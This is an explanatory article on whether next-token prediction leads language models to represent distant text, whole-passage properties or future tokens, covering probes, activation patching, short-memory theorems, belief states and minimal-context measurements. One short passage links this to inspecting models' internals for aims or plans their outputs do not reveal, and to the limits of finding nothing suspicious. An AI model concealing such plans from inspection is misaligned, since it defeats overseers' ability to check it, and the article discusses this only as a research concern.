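# Does next-token prediction teach language models more than local context?

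## What counts as a representation beyond local context

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train nearly all large language models by next-token prediction, in which the model must give high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, given all the tokens before it. In ordinary prose, the few dozen tokens just before a given one usually provide much of the information needed to predict it. It is therefore an open question whether this training also produces internal representations of text far back, of the passage as a whole, or of words the model has yet to write.

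### The next-token loss

For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity that training drives down is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where the sum runs over every position t. Each term is a penalty for surprise at one token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 nats, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. The average over a large body of text is the cross-entropy between the source of the text and the model. It cannot fall below the entropy of the source, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and a model reaches that floor only by matching the true probabilities at every position. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. A loss of 2 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, the uncertainty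 of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

The training loss weights every token equally, whether it is "of" or the murderer's name in a detective novel. Distant text can lower the loss only at tokens where it changes the prediction.

This loss still matters for the newest systems. Reinforcement learning now follows next-token training and teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, but Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss measures the raw model before that stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes current methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Progress on the loss has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used figures that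 OpenAI published for a fixed set of its own code to estimate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

### Hidden states and attention

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every position of a text through the same stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds two further vectors to it, so that after layer ℓ the position holds

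hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output).

This running total is the hidden state at that position, also known as the residual stream. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and that each hidden state has 5,376 entries. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 62,000 hidden states. At each position, the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state.

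The MLP, a small neural network, works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, an attention head computes three vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the current hidden state. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give the example of "bank", which has the same vector in every sentence until attention to "river" or "deposit" determines its meaning. In a next-token predictor, a mask restricts the comparison to the current position and earlier ones, because the later tokens include the one being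 predicted.

Attention lets a model use distant text without summarizing it. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C, then a long stretch of other material, then A B again. A small transformer can predict C with two attention heads. The first head writes into each position the identity of the token just before it, so the hidden state at C records that B came before it. At the second B, the other head attends to the position marked as following B and copies C from it. The hidden states in between don't need to hold any information about C.

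Older recurrent networks carried a fixed-size state from word to word and could not recover anything that state dropped. A transformer's memory grows with the text instead. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this removes any inherent pressure to compress the past into a compact state, let alone a belief state, which is a summary sufficient for predicting the whole future. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and adds a term to the training loss to create that pressure. So when a transformer correctly answers a question about page one while processing page forty, this shows that it can access page one, but not that its hidden states on pages two to thirty-nine held the answer.

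### Three meanings of "non-local"

A local feature is a property of the current token and its near neighbours, such as part of speech. Researchers use "non-local" for at least three other kinds of content, and a short story fragment can illustrate all of them:

> Marta locked the brass key in the flour tin on the night the river rose. [Several hundred words follow about the flood, a boat and her brother.] In the morning she waded into the kitchen and lifted down the

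The hidden state at the final "the" could contain several kinds of information. Some is local, such as that this token is an article and that a noun phrase is under way. The flour tin is information from far back, since the text mentions it once, several hundred words earlier. Other information concerns lasting properties of the text or its source, such as that the passage is a third-person story, that the house is under water, and that the key is where Marta left it. Such a property may hold over many tokens without any one of them stating it, as a list of moves in a board game implies a position on the board. The hidden state may also contain information about tokens after the next one. If the next token is "flour", a hidden state that already singles out "tin", or the "key" that Marta will take from it, contains information about tokens that the loss at this position does not score.

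These meanings are easy to confuse because one finding can fit several of them. If a researcher can read "tin" out of the hidden state at "the", that could be a trace of the first sentence or an anticipation of the word after next. Changing the story can distinguish the two. Suppose Marta's brother moves the key to the kitchen clock midway through. The tin is still in the earlier text, but the sentence should now end with the clock. If the hidden state still yields "tin" and not "clock", it holds a trace of the first sentence.

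Nearby words can also reveal a property that holds throughout a text. "Lifted" alone shows that the story is in the past tense, and "waded into the kitchen" strongly hints at the flood. Decoding the tense or the flood from the hidden state would therefore not show that the model had retained anything from the opening.

### What a probe shows

Researchers test for a property in hidden states by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from a hidden state h. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where the weights W and b are learned from labelled examples and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about the property. Failure is less informative, since the hidden states may encode the property in a form that the probe cannot extract.

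A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict a token several places ahead in general text and compared them with a predictor that used only token frequencies. At eight tokens ahead, the probes had no clear advantage. For a lasting property, such as a text's topic, a fair baseline is a classifier that receives only the last few tokens. A probe that identifies the topic is weak evidence of a representation beyond local context if the nearest ten words are enough to identify it just as well.

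A subtler worry is that the probe, rather than the language model, may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe could have reached its score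 on the real task largely by memorising.

If a hidden state preserves the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can compute almost anything from it, including properties the model itself never computed. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and advise caution when only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, adapting the labels to whatever shortcut is likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes sort hidden states from a chain of reasoning by whether transplanting them succeeded. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state came from. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link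 between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same control is also useful in any search for non-local content, because position in a text correlates with many other properties.

### From encoded to used

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from sentence-processing models of the time, even where the models could not have used those properties for their task.

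Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by changing that state while the model runs. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in the property of interest, copy the hidden state at one layer and position from one run into the other, and then continue the run. If the output shifts towards the output for the input that supplied the copy, the copied state carried information that later computation uses. Steering instead replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is often the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of input and α sets the strength. Researchers can also remove the component of h along a probe's direction and see whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the model may still have been using the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

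Ma and Rui applied both kinds of test to rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and asked for a second line that rhymed with it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes on the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and did so far better than probes a few words into the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a prompt that ended in a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, at any layer, although making the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well in both. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other two models is far larger than that uncertainty.

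One plausible explanation for the unused information is that attention copied the sound of the rhyme word to the line break, which comes right after that word or one comma later. A probe for the future rhyme would then succeed by reading the sound of a word that had just appeared.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found on one set of texts may fail on another, and that adding it can disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma uses the rhyme information at the line break during ordinary writing, or whether that information has an effect only when someone inserts it.

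### Why the loss makes this a puzzle

The loss at position t scores only the prediction of xₜ₊₁, but in many cases the hidden state there seems to hold more than what helps predict that token. On certain synthetic tasks, researchers have found hidden states that contain only what helps predict the next token, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) note in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. In the board game Othello, for instance, the contents of many squares do not affect which moves are legal next, so a model that predicts legal moves could ignore them at that point.

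Neither probes nor interventions explain how training produced such features, because both examine a finished model, where a component may do a different job from the one it first formed to do. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which copying attention heads, which find C after the second B, later turned into heads that infer a task from a few examples. Patching the final model would reveal only the later job. An explanation of origins has to follow the training signal, which includes more than the error on the next token. Later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, so errors on later tokens can also adjust what the model computes at earlier positions, which is the idea behind pre-caching. The rival "breadcrumbs" hypothesis holds that features computed for the next token also happen to be useful for later ones.

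People who inspect a model's internals are often looking for aims or plans that its output does not reveal. Whether hidden states hold more than local information determines where to look and how much can be learned from a single state. If they hold mostly local information, finding nothing suspicious in one of them rules out very little.

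## What theory says next-token prediction should reward

A next-token predictor outputs one distribution at a time, but those distributions together fix the probability of every possible text. By the chain rule of probability,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

so a model with the right next-token probabilities after every prefix also has the right distribution over whole texts. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, express the same fact in terms of the loss. If L(q) is the average loss per token of a model q on texts of n tokens from a source p, then

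n · L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of whole texts, which doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss in nats from using q's probabilities on texts that come from p. Lowering the next-token loss therefore lowers the per-token mismatch between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one by the same amount, so the objective already includes coherence over a thousand pages.

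The equivalence doesn't account for how much computation prediction takes. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number. A program that writes such texts can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a next-token predictor has to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The chain rule also concerns only outputs. A model could satisfy it by recomputing everything from the full prefix at each position, in which case the hidden state at the fiftieth word of a novel might hold little beyond what is needed to predict the fifty-first.

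### One symbol and 98 zeros

To illustrate the difference, suppose a toy source produces texts of 100 tokens. Each text starts with X or Y with equal probability, continues with 98 zeros, and ends by repeating its first symbol. Suppose also that the model has access to each token's position.

The best possible predictor has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats on the opening, which nothing can predict, and no loss after that. A predictor that retains no information about the opening can do no better than even odds at token 100, which adds another 0.693 nats. Averaged over the text, this extra loss is only about 0.007 nats per token, even though the model gets half of its endings wrong.

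Feng and Meng (2026) prove in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* that if two histories lead a recurrent network to the same state, the network will also be in the same state after any common continuation. For example, if its state is the same after "X000" as after "Y000", it will stay the same however many zeros follow, and the network will make the same prediction in both cases. To predict a different ending for each sequence, the network must therefore carry the first symbol through every zero, although only the state at the last zero needs it for its own prediction.

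A transformer can leave the symbol at position 1 and fetch it by attention at the last zero. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives a formula for what a hidden state may omit. Let π be the true next-token distribution after the full history, and let π̄(z) be the average of π over all the histories that produce the same hidden state z. Even the best readout of z then has an expected loss above the optimum by exactly

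E[ KL(π ‖ π̄(z)) ].

At each of the first 97 zeros, the next token is another zero whichever symbol opened the text. The two histories have the same π, so merging them doesn't increase the loss. At the last zero, π puts all its weight on X for one history and all of it on Y for the other. Merging them averages the two to half and half, which increases the loss at that position by ln 2. To minimize next-token loss, a transformer therefore needs the opening symbol in its final-layer hidden state at only the last of the 98 zeros.

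### How little a short memory can cost

The 0.007 nats are an instance of a general bound. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, consider any distribution M over sequences and a predictor that sees only the last w tokens but gives the true conditional distribution for them. Let I(M) be the mutual information between past and future, meaning how much everything so far reduces the uncertainty about everything still to come, averaged over all the points at which one could cut the sequence. The theorem is

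average over t of E[ KL( p(xₜ | all earlier tokens) ‖ p(xₜ | last w tokens) ) ] ≤ I(M) / w.

The proof uses the fact that the predictor's error at token t equals the information about xₜ that is in the text beyond the window but not in the window. For any block of w tokens, the mutual information between everything before the block and everything from its start onwards is a sum of non-negative shares, one for each of those later tokens. Each share within the block is at least as large as the predictor's error at that token. The errors in the block therefore add up to no more than the total mutual information, and dividing by w gives the bound. Informally, when the predictor does worse on a token because it lacks the earlier text, that token reveals some of the missing information and is then inside the window. This limits the total error, because the earlier text holds only a limited amount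 of information about later tokens.

We can apply the theorem to the toy source by placing many such texts end to end. The two sides of a cut share ln 2 nats if the cut falls inside a text, because the opening is on one side and the ending on the other, and they share nothing if it falls between texts. Of every 100 cuts, 99 fall inside a text, so I(M) = 0.99 × 0.693 = 0.686 nats. For a window of 98 tokens, the bound is 0.686/98 = 0.0070 nats per token, and the true error is 0.0069. For a window of 10, the bound rises to 0.069, but the true error is still 0.0069. A window of 99 reaches the opening and has no error.

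The bound does not depend on distance. Lengthening the run of zeros to 9,998 hardly changes the shared information, but it lowers the average loss from forgetting to 0.00007 nats per token. The same holds for a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among a fixed set of internal states and emits tokens. With n internal states, I(M) is at most log n, so a window of (log n)/ε tokens achieves an average error of ε even if the starting state affects the output indefinitely. Sharan and colleagues also show that for some of these sources, the window cannot be shortened by more than a constant factor without increasing the error. They interpret the theorem partly as a criticism of weighting every token equally, and suggest scoring models at selected tokens or giving rare tokens more weight.

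The predictor in the theorem has the exact distribution for every possible window. A real model has to generalise from regularities in the text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ windows of length ten, far more than any corpus could cover. Some of those regularities may be non-local, so the theorem does not imply that trained models will have short memories.

The theorem is also strongest when I(M) is small and fixed, but in natural language I(M) appears to grow with the length of the text. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half of a passage helps predict the second half. In books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, the information shared by the two halves grew as Lᵝ, where L is the passage length, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of β range from about 0.5 to 0.95. If the window has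 to grow at the same rate, a text a hundred times longer needs a window ten times longer at β = 0.5 and about eighty times longer at β = 0.95.

Chen and colleagues warn against judging this from pairs of distant tokens. In a text of one symbol repeated 100 times, the first and last tokens share as much information as they do in the X/Y text, yet the token just before the last is enough to predict it. They look instead at how much information two whole stretches of text share. To capture all of it, a model needs a record of the past that grows at least as fast as this shared information does when the text gets longer. A transformer's memory grows fast enough, but a recurrent network's state has a fixed size. On passages of 4,096 tokens from the old books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a recurrent-style Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well at early positions,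 and GPT-2 did better at later ones.

### What minimising the loss can guarantee

Cao and Vempala ask what must be true of a recurrent network once training has made its next-token loss as low as its size allows. They judge the network with a tester, a program that receives a prefix and the k tokens after it and outputs 1 if something looks wrong and 0 otherwise. It might check the steps of a calculation. The tester's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones, averaged over all positions in real texts.

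Suppose a tester has advantage α. One can then improve the model by making flagged continuations less likely:

q′(block | prefix) ∝ q(block | prefix) · e^(−α·d),

where d is the tester's output. Blocks that overlap cannot all change at once, so the construction divides the text into separate blocks of k tokens and uses whichever of the k possible starting points gives the tester its largest advantage. Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token.

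The improved model also has to be a recurrent network of reasonable size. To turn the new block probabilities into next-token probabilities, it runs through every possible k-token continuation. It stores the recurrent state from the start of the block and uses a second copy as scratch space. Because it duplicates only the state, not the whole network, the state grows by a fixed amount with each improvement, and the network grows roughly with the square of the number of improvements.

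This result applies to ordinary loss minimisation because nobody needs to find the tester. If the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k over the best network of the current size, no tester within the size limit has an advantage above ε against the smaller network, since such a tester could have been used to improve the loss by more. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log V, and no loss is below zero, so at most 4k·log V/ε² steps in size can improve the loss by ε²/4k or more. If the starting size is chosen at random from a range ten times that long, one comparison with the next size up is enough to find a smaller improvement than this with probability 0.9.

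For testers of up to s nodes and a vocabulary of fixed size, the resulting network has on the order of

k²(s + k) / ε⁴

nodes, however long the documents are. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ × (s + 100), before an unknown constant. The number of steps the network runs for is much worse and grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think some of this is unavoidable, because texts such as factorisations are easy to check and hard to produce.

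The theorem assumes that training finds a network with the lowest expected loss among all networks within the limits on size and running time. It does not analyse gradient descent or the amount of data needed. That assumption can fail. Teacher forcing trains a model on the true earlier tokens instead of its own outputs, and Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that on some tasks this method never produces an accurate next-token predictor.

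The toy source shows why this theorem and the short-memory bound are compatible. Suppose a tester flags any text whose last symbol differs from its first. It flags half the texts from a model that has forgotten the first symbol, but only when the k tokens it examines include the last one, which happens at k of the 100 positions. Its advantage is therefore 0.005k, or 0.05 for k = 10. The forgetful model thus meets the guarantee for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.01, which a network can meet only by getting most endings right. Both theorems average over positions, so a rare failure counts for little. Sharan and colleagues limit how much forgetting can raise the average loss, and Cao and Vempala describe a network whose loss is low enough that even small increases matter.

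Feng and Meng find a similar effect in the memory needed to generate text from simple two-state sources. If the total error over T tokens must stay below ε, a network whose state depends only on the tokens it has emitted needs on the order of log(T/ε) bits. If the limit is instead a fixed error per token, which is how perplexity measures error, the memory needed no longer grows with T.

### When a model must track belief states

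In a recurrent network, a guarantee about outputs is also a guarantee about the state, because everything the network uses from the past has to pass through it. To say what a single hidden state would need in general, theorists use the belief state, the summary that is sufficient for predicting the whole future. Formally, a function b of the text so far is a belief state if

P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | b(x₁, …, xₜ)) = P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | x₁, …, xₜ).

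The full text so far is trivially a belief state, so a transformer that stores all its earlier hidden states always has one in its memory. The open question is whether a single hidden state contains one.

For a hidden Markov model, the natural belief state is a list η of the probabilities that the source is in each of its internal states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a token x as

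η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x before it appeared, so the formula is Bayes' rule. In the toy source, η is split evenly between the possible openings before the first token and gives the actual opening probability 1 from then on. The beliefs after "X000" and "Y000" differ completely but give the same next-token predictions.

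For some sources, however, a model that predicts the next token correctly must also carry the information needed to forecast the whole future. Feng and Meng describe an alarm that sounds with probability 0.1 when a machine is in a calm regime and 0.9 when it is in a troubled one. The regime persists from one step to the next with probability 0.8. If u is the current probability that the next step is in the troubled regime, the next alarm has probability 0.1 + 0.8u. Starting from even odds, one alarm raises u to 0.74 and a second raises it to 0.78, which gives alarm probabilities of 0.69 and 0.72. Each value of u gives a different alarm probability, so a hidden state that gives the right alarm probability also determines u, and therefore the forecast for all later steps.

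The other way to force belief states is to constrain how the model updates its hidden state. Teoh and colleagues prove that a hidden state must be a belief state if it gives the right next-token distribution and, together with the next token, determines the distribution of the next hidden state. Recurrent networks meet the second condition by design. In the toy source, the argument works backwards from the end. The state at the last zero must identify the opening. Since that state depends only on the previous state and a zero, the previous state must identify the opening too, and so on back to the first token.

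An ordinary transformer does not have to form a belief state in its final layer to predict the next token as well as possible. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with a source that produces only ACA and BCB. Their model's final layer assigns the same vector to the prefixes A and B, since C follows both. It can still assign different vectors to AC and BC because the model rereads the full prefix at each step. The model has the lowest possible loss, ln 2 on the first token and zero afterwards, yet its final-layer vector after the first token is not a belief state. Some earlier layer must still distinguish A from B at position 1 so that later positions can look up which one occurred.

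Two belief states with the same next-token distribution may thus merge in that final vector without increasing the loss, but the loss doesn't require them to merge. Hong constructs a perfect next-token predictor whose hidden state has an extra component that the output ignores, and Shai and colleagues found that small transformers trained on simple sources keep some of the distinctions they don't need for next-token prediction. The loss also doesn't determine the coordinates of the hidden state. Hong notes that multiplying every final hidden state by an invertible matrix G and the output weights by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, likewise concludes that token prediction generally selects a family of equivalent representations rather than a single one. Theory therefore can't predict which direction in a hidden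 state will represent the information that the state must contain.

### When hidden states encode concepts

A belief state concerns the source's internal states, whatever those are. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask when next-token prediction would recover concepts that people recognise, such as topic or sentiment. In their model of text, a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y:

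p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c).

Once the concepts are known, the context gives no further information about the next token. The concepts may influence one another in any pattern without loops, and the text does not have to determine them completely.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned the true next-token distribution exactly. The output vectors of different tokens must vary enough to span every dimension of the hidden state, a condition that randomly initialised networks meet almost surely. Context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. Exchanging one next token for another must also change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, both with and without the context. Under these conditions the final hidden state is approximately

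f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where i runs over all combinations of concepts, and A and b do not depend on the context. The hidden state is then a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given everything so far, which would explain why linear probes and steering often work.

How much information remains after multiplying by A is less certain. The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* on the ICLR conference's website describes the transformation as linear and invertible, but the full paper's abstract describes it only as linear. The weaker wording is safer because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a hidden state in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries, so a matrix that maps one to the other cannot be invertible.

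The entries of A also depend on how probable each combination of concepts is given each possible next token. If two combinations are equally probable given any next token, their columns in A are identical, and swapping their probabilities leaves the hidden state unchanged. "This text opened with X" and "this text opened with Y" are such a pair in the middle of the zeros. The toy source does not meet the theorem's conditions because some of its probabilities are zero, but A would also have identical columns for combinations that differ only in a concept that matters later.

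Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. They used 27 sets of contrasting examples from earlier work, each varying one binary concept. For each concept, they compared the direction in which the hidden state moved with the weights of a linear classifier. As the theorem predicts, each classifier's weights aligned much more with its own concept's direction than with the others. The examples come from a dataset of analogies, where the contrast is in the words themselves, so they give little evidence about information a model has carried from much earlier in the text.

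## How much distant text is needed to predict the next token

Researchers can measure how much distant text helps a model by shortening or scrambling the text before a token and recording how much worse the model predicts that token. This method doesn't require examining the model's hidden states.

### Truncation and shuffling

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues tested how an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, uses context in news articles and Wikipedia. With only the most recent 150 tokens of news text, or 250 of Wikipedia, the model's perplexity was within about 1% of its value with full context. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only the last 10 tokens, while predicting infrequent words required more than 200. When the model had 300 tokens of context, shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the loss, but replacing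 it with random training text increased the loss. This suggests that the LSTM used information about which words appeared that far back, but hardly used their order.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) applied similar tests to the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that accepts about 8,000 tokens. On books from before 1919, average perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context, and scrambling up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens barely changed it. But about a tenth of the sampled tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one book, the model used the heading "Chapter IV" to help predict "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens later. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on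 the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

Distant text lowers even the average loss of newer models. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web text, mostly in passages of 4,096 tokens. The average loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context (roughly 2,000 tokens), with no sign of a plateau. It also kept falling on Wikipedia, but seemed to level off on poetry. About half of the fall in average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that the models predicted with near certainty, and the rest came from a slow shift in all the other predictions.

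### Minimal context length

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, asked how much context each individual prediction needs. For a text s and its true next token t, they define the minimal context length as

The minimum context length of a text s followed by the token t, written MCL(s | t), is the smallest ℓ for which the model, given only the last ℓ tokens of s, ranks t as the most likely next token, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second most likely token.

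Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's highest and second-highest token probabilities. The margin of 0.2 excludes cases where the right token is only slightly more likely than the second-ranked token.

To find this length, Vakilian and colleagues first show the model only the last 32 tokens. If the model does not predict the true token with enough confidence, they lengthen the window by 16 tokens, or by 64 in long documents, and try again. They mask attention to the earlier text instead of deleting it, so every visible token keeps its original position.

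They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, and took 10,000 predictions from each of six datasets. Three datasets contain shorter texts (Reddit stories, news and Wikipedia) and three contain documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens (US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters). In the long documents, 75 to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 75% on government reports, while on news and Wikipedia about 80% of predictions needed at most the last 64 tokens.

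The remaining predictions form a long tail. The number of predictions that need a given length of context falls roughly as a power of that length, with an exponent between −2 and −2.5 for shorter texts and between −1.5 and −2 for long ones. In long texts, doubling the context length therefore divides the number of predictions by 2.8 to 4. If this pattern continued in even longer texts, the mean minimal context would keep growing with text length, even though most predictions would still need fewer than 100 tokens.

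The pattern was similar in Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, at confidence margins down to 0.05, in eight languages, and in medical, mathematical and programming texts. It does not seem to result from splitting words into tokens, since the first tokens of split words, the later tokens and whole words all had similar distributions. Adjectives and adverbs needed long contexts slightly more often than nouns and verbs.

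### Matching the whole prediction

Minimal context length depends on a single token, the one that happened to come next. A short window may be enough to put that token first and still give quite different odds for the alternatives. Vakilian and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the shortest window whose full set of next-token probabilities is close to the full-context set. They measure closeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average,

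JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ).

The distribution-aware minimal context length is the smallest window for which the model's next-token distribution is within a distance of ε from its full-context distribution. Vakilian and colleagues set ε to 0.1 or 0.2. Computing this length does not require knowing the true next token.

Marta's story illustrates both measures. Suppose the passage up to "lifted down the" is 800 tokens long, the true next token is "flour", and the model assigns probability to only three candidates. The distances below use natural logarithms.

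| Visible tokens | "flour" | "kettle" | "lamp" | Lead of "flour" | Distance to full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 96 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 352 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0 |

"Flour" already ranks first with 32 tokens of context, but its lead doesn't pass 0.2 until 96 tokens, so the minimal context length is 96. Testing only these four windows gives a distribution-aware length of 352 for ε = 0.2 and 800 for ε = 0.1. The prediction therefore counts as short-context by the first measure, even though the second requires the whole passage when ε = 0.1.

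Real texts show a similar gap. For Llama-3-8B on government reports, 96 tokens were enough for 75% of predictions by the first measure but only 36% by the second. With 64 tokens, the shares were 81% and 45% on news, and 78% and 32% on Wikipedia.

At ε = 0.2 the distribution of lengths still leans clearly towards short contexts, but at 0.1 it is flatter and sometimes U-shaped, with many predictions needing either very little text or nearly all of it. A strict threshold counts small changes in the relative probabilities of plausible tokens, and distant text often causes such changes. The full context always has a distance of zero from itself, so a prediction is counted as needing all of the text if no shorter window comes close enough. The U-shape comes mainly from shorter texts, especially those of up to 200 tokens.

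### From short contexts to local features

Even if most tokens need little context, it does not follow that next-token prediction mostly teaches models local features.

One is that Vakilian and colleagues kept only the predictions that the model got right, with confidence, from the full context. This makes sense for their purpose, since the context a token requires has no clear meaning if the model fails even with the full context. But if a model of this size can't use a clue 5,000 tokens back, it will often get the token wrong, and the token then drops out of the sample. A stronger model might predict it correctly and add it to the long tail. The similar results for smaller Llama models are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show what happens well above 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' estimates from Llama 3.1 405B don't show this either, because they don't give the context needed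 for individual tokens.

The measure is also coarse for short contexts. In the two collections that Khandelwal and colleagues used, sentences averaged 21 to 24 tokens, so a 32-token window usually holds a full sentence. A token with a minimal context length of 32 could complete a stock phrase, or it could depend on the structure of the whole sentence. A 96-token window can also reveal non-local features that persist through the text, such as its topic.

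Counting tokens also ignores how much each one contributes to the loss. Suppose that hiding distant text raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of 98 tokens in every 100 and by 4 nats on each of the other two. Those two tokens then account for 89% of the total increase. The short-memory theorem limits the average increase in loss from forgetting, but the increase need not be spread evenly over tokens.

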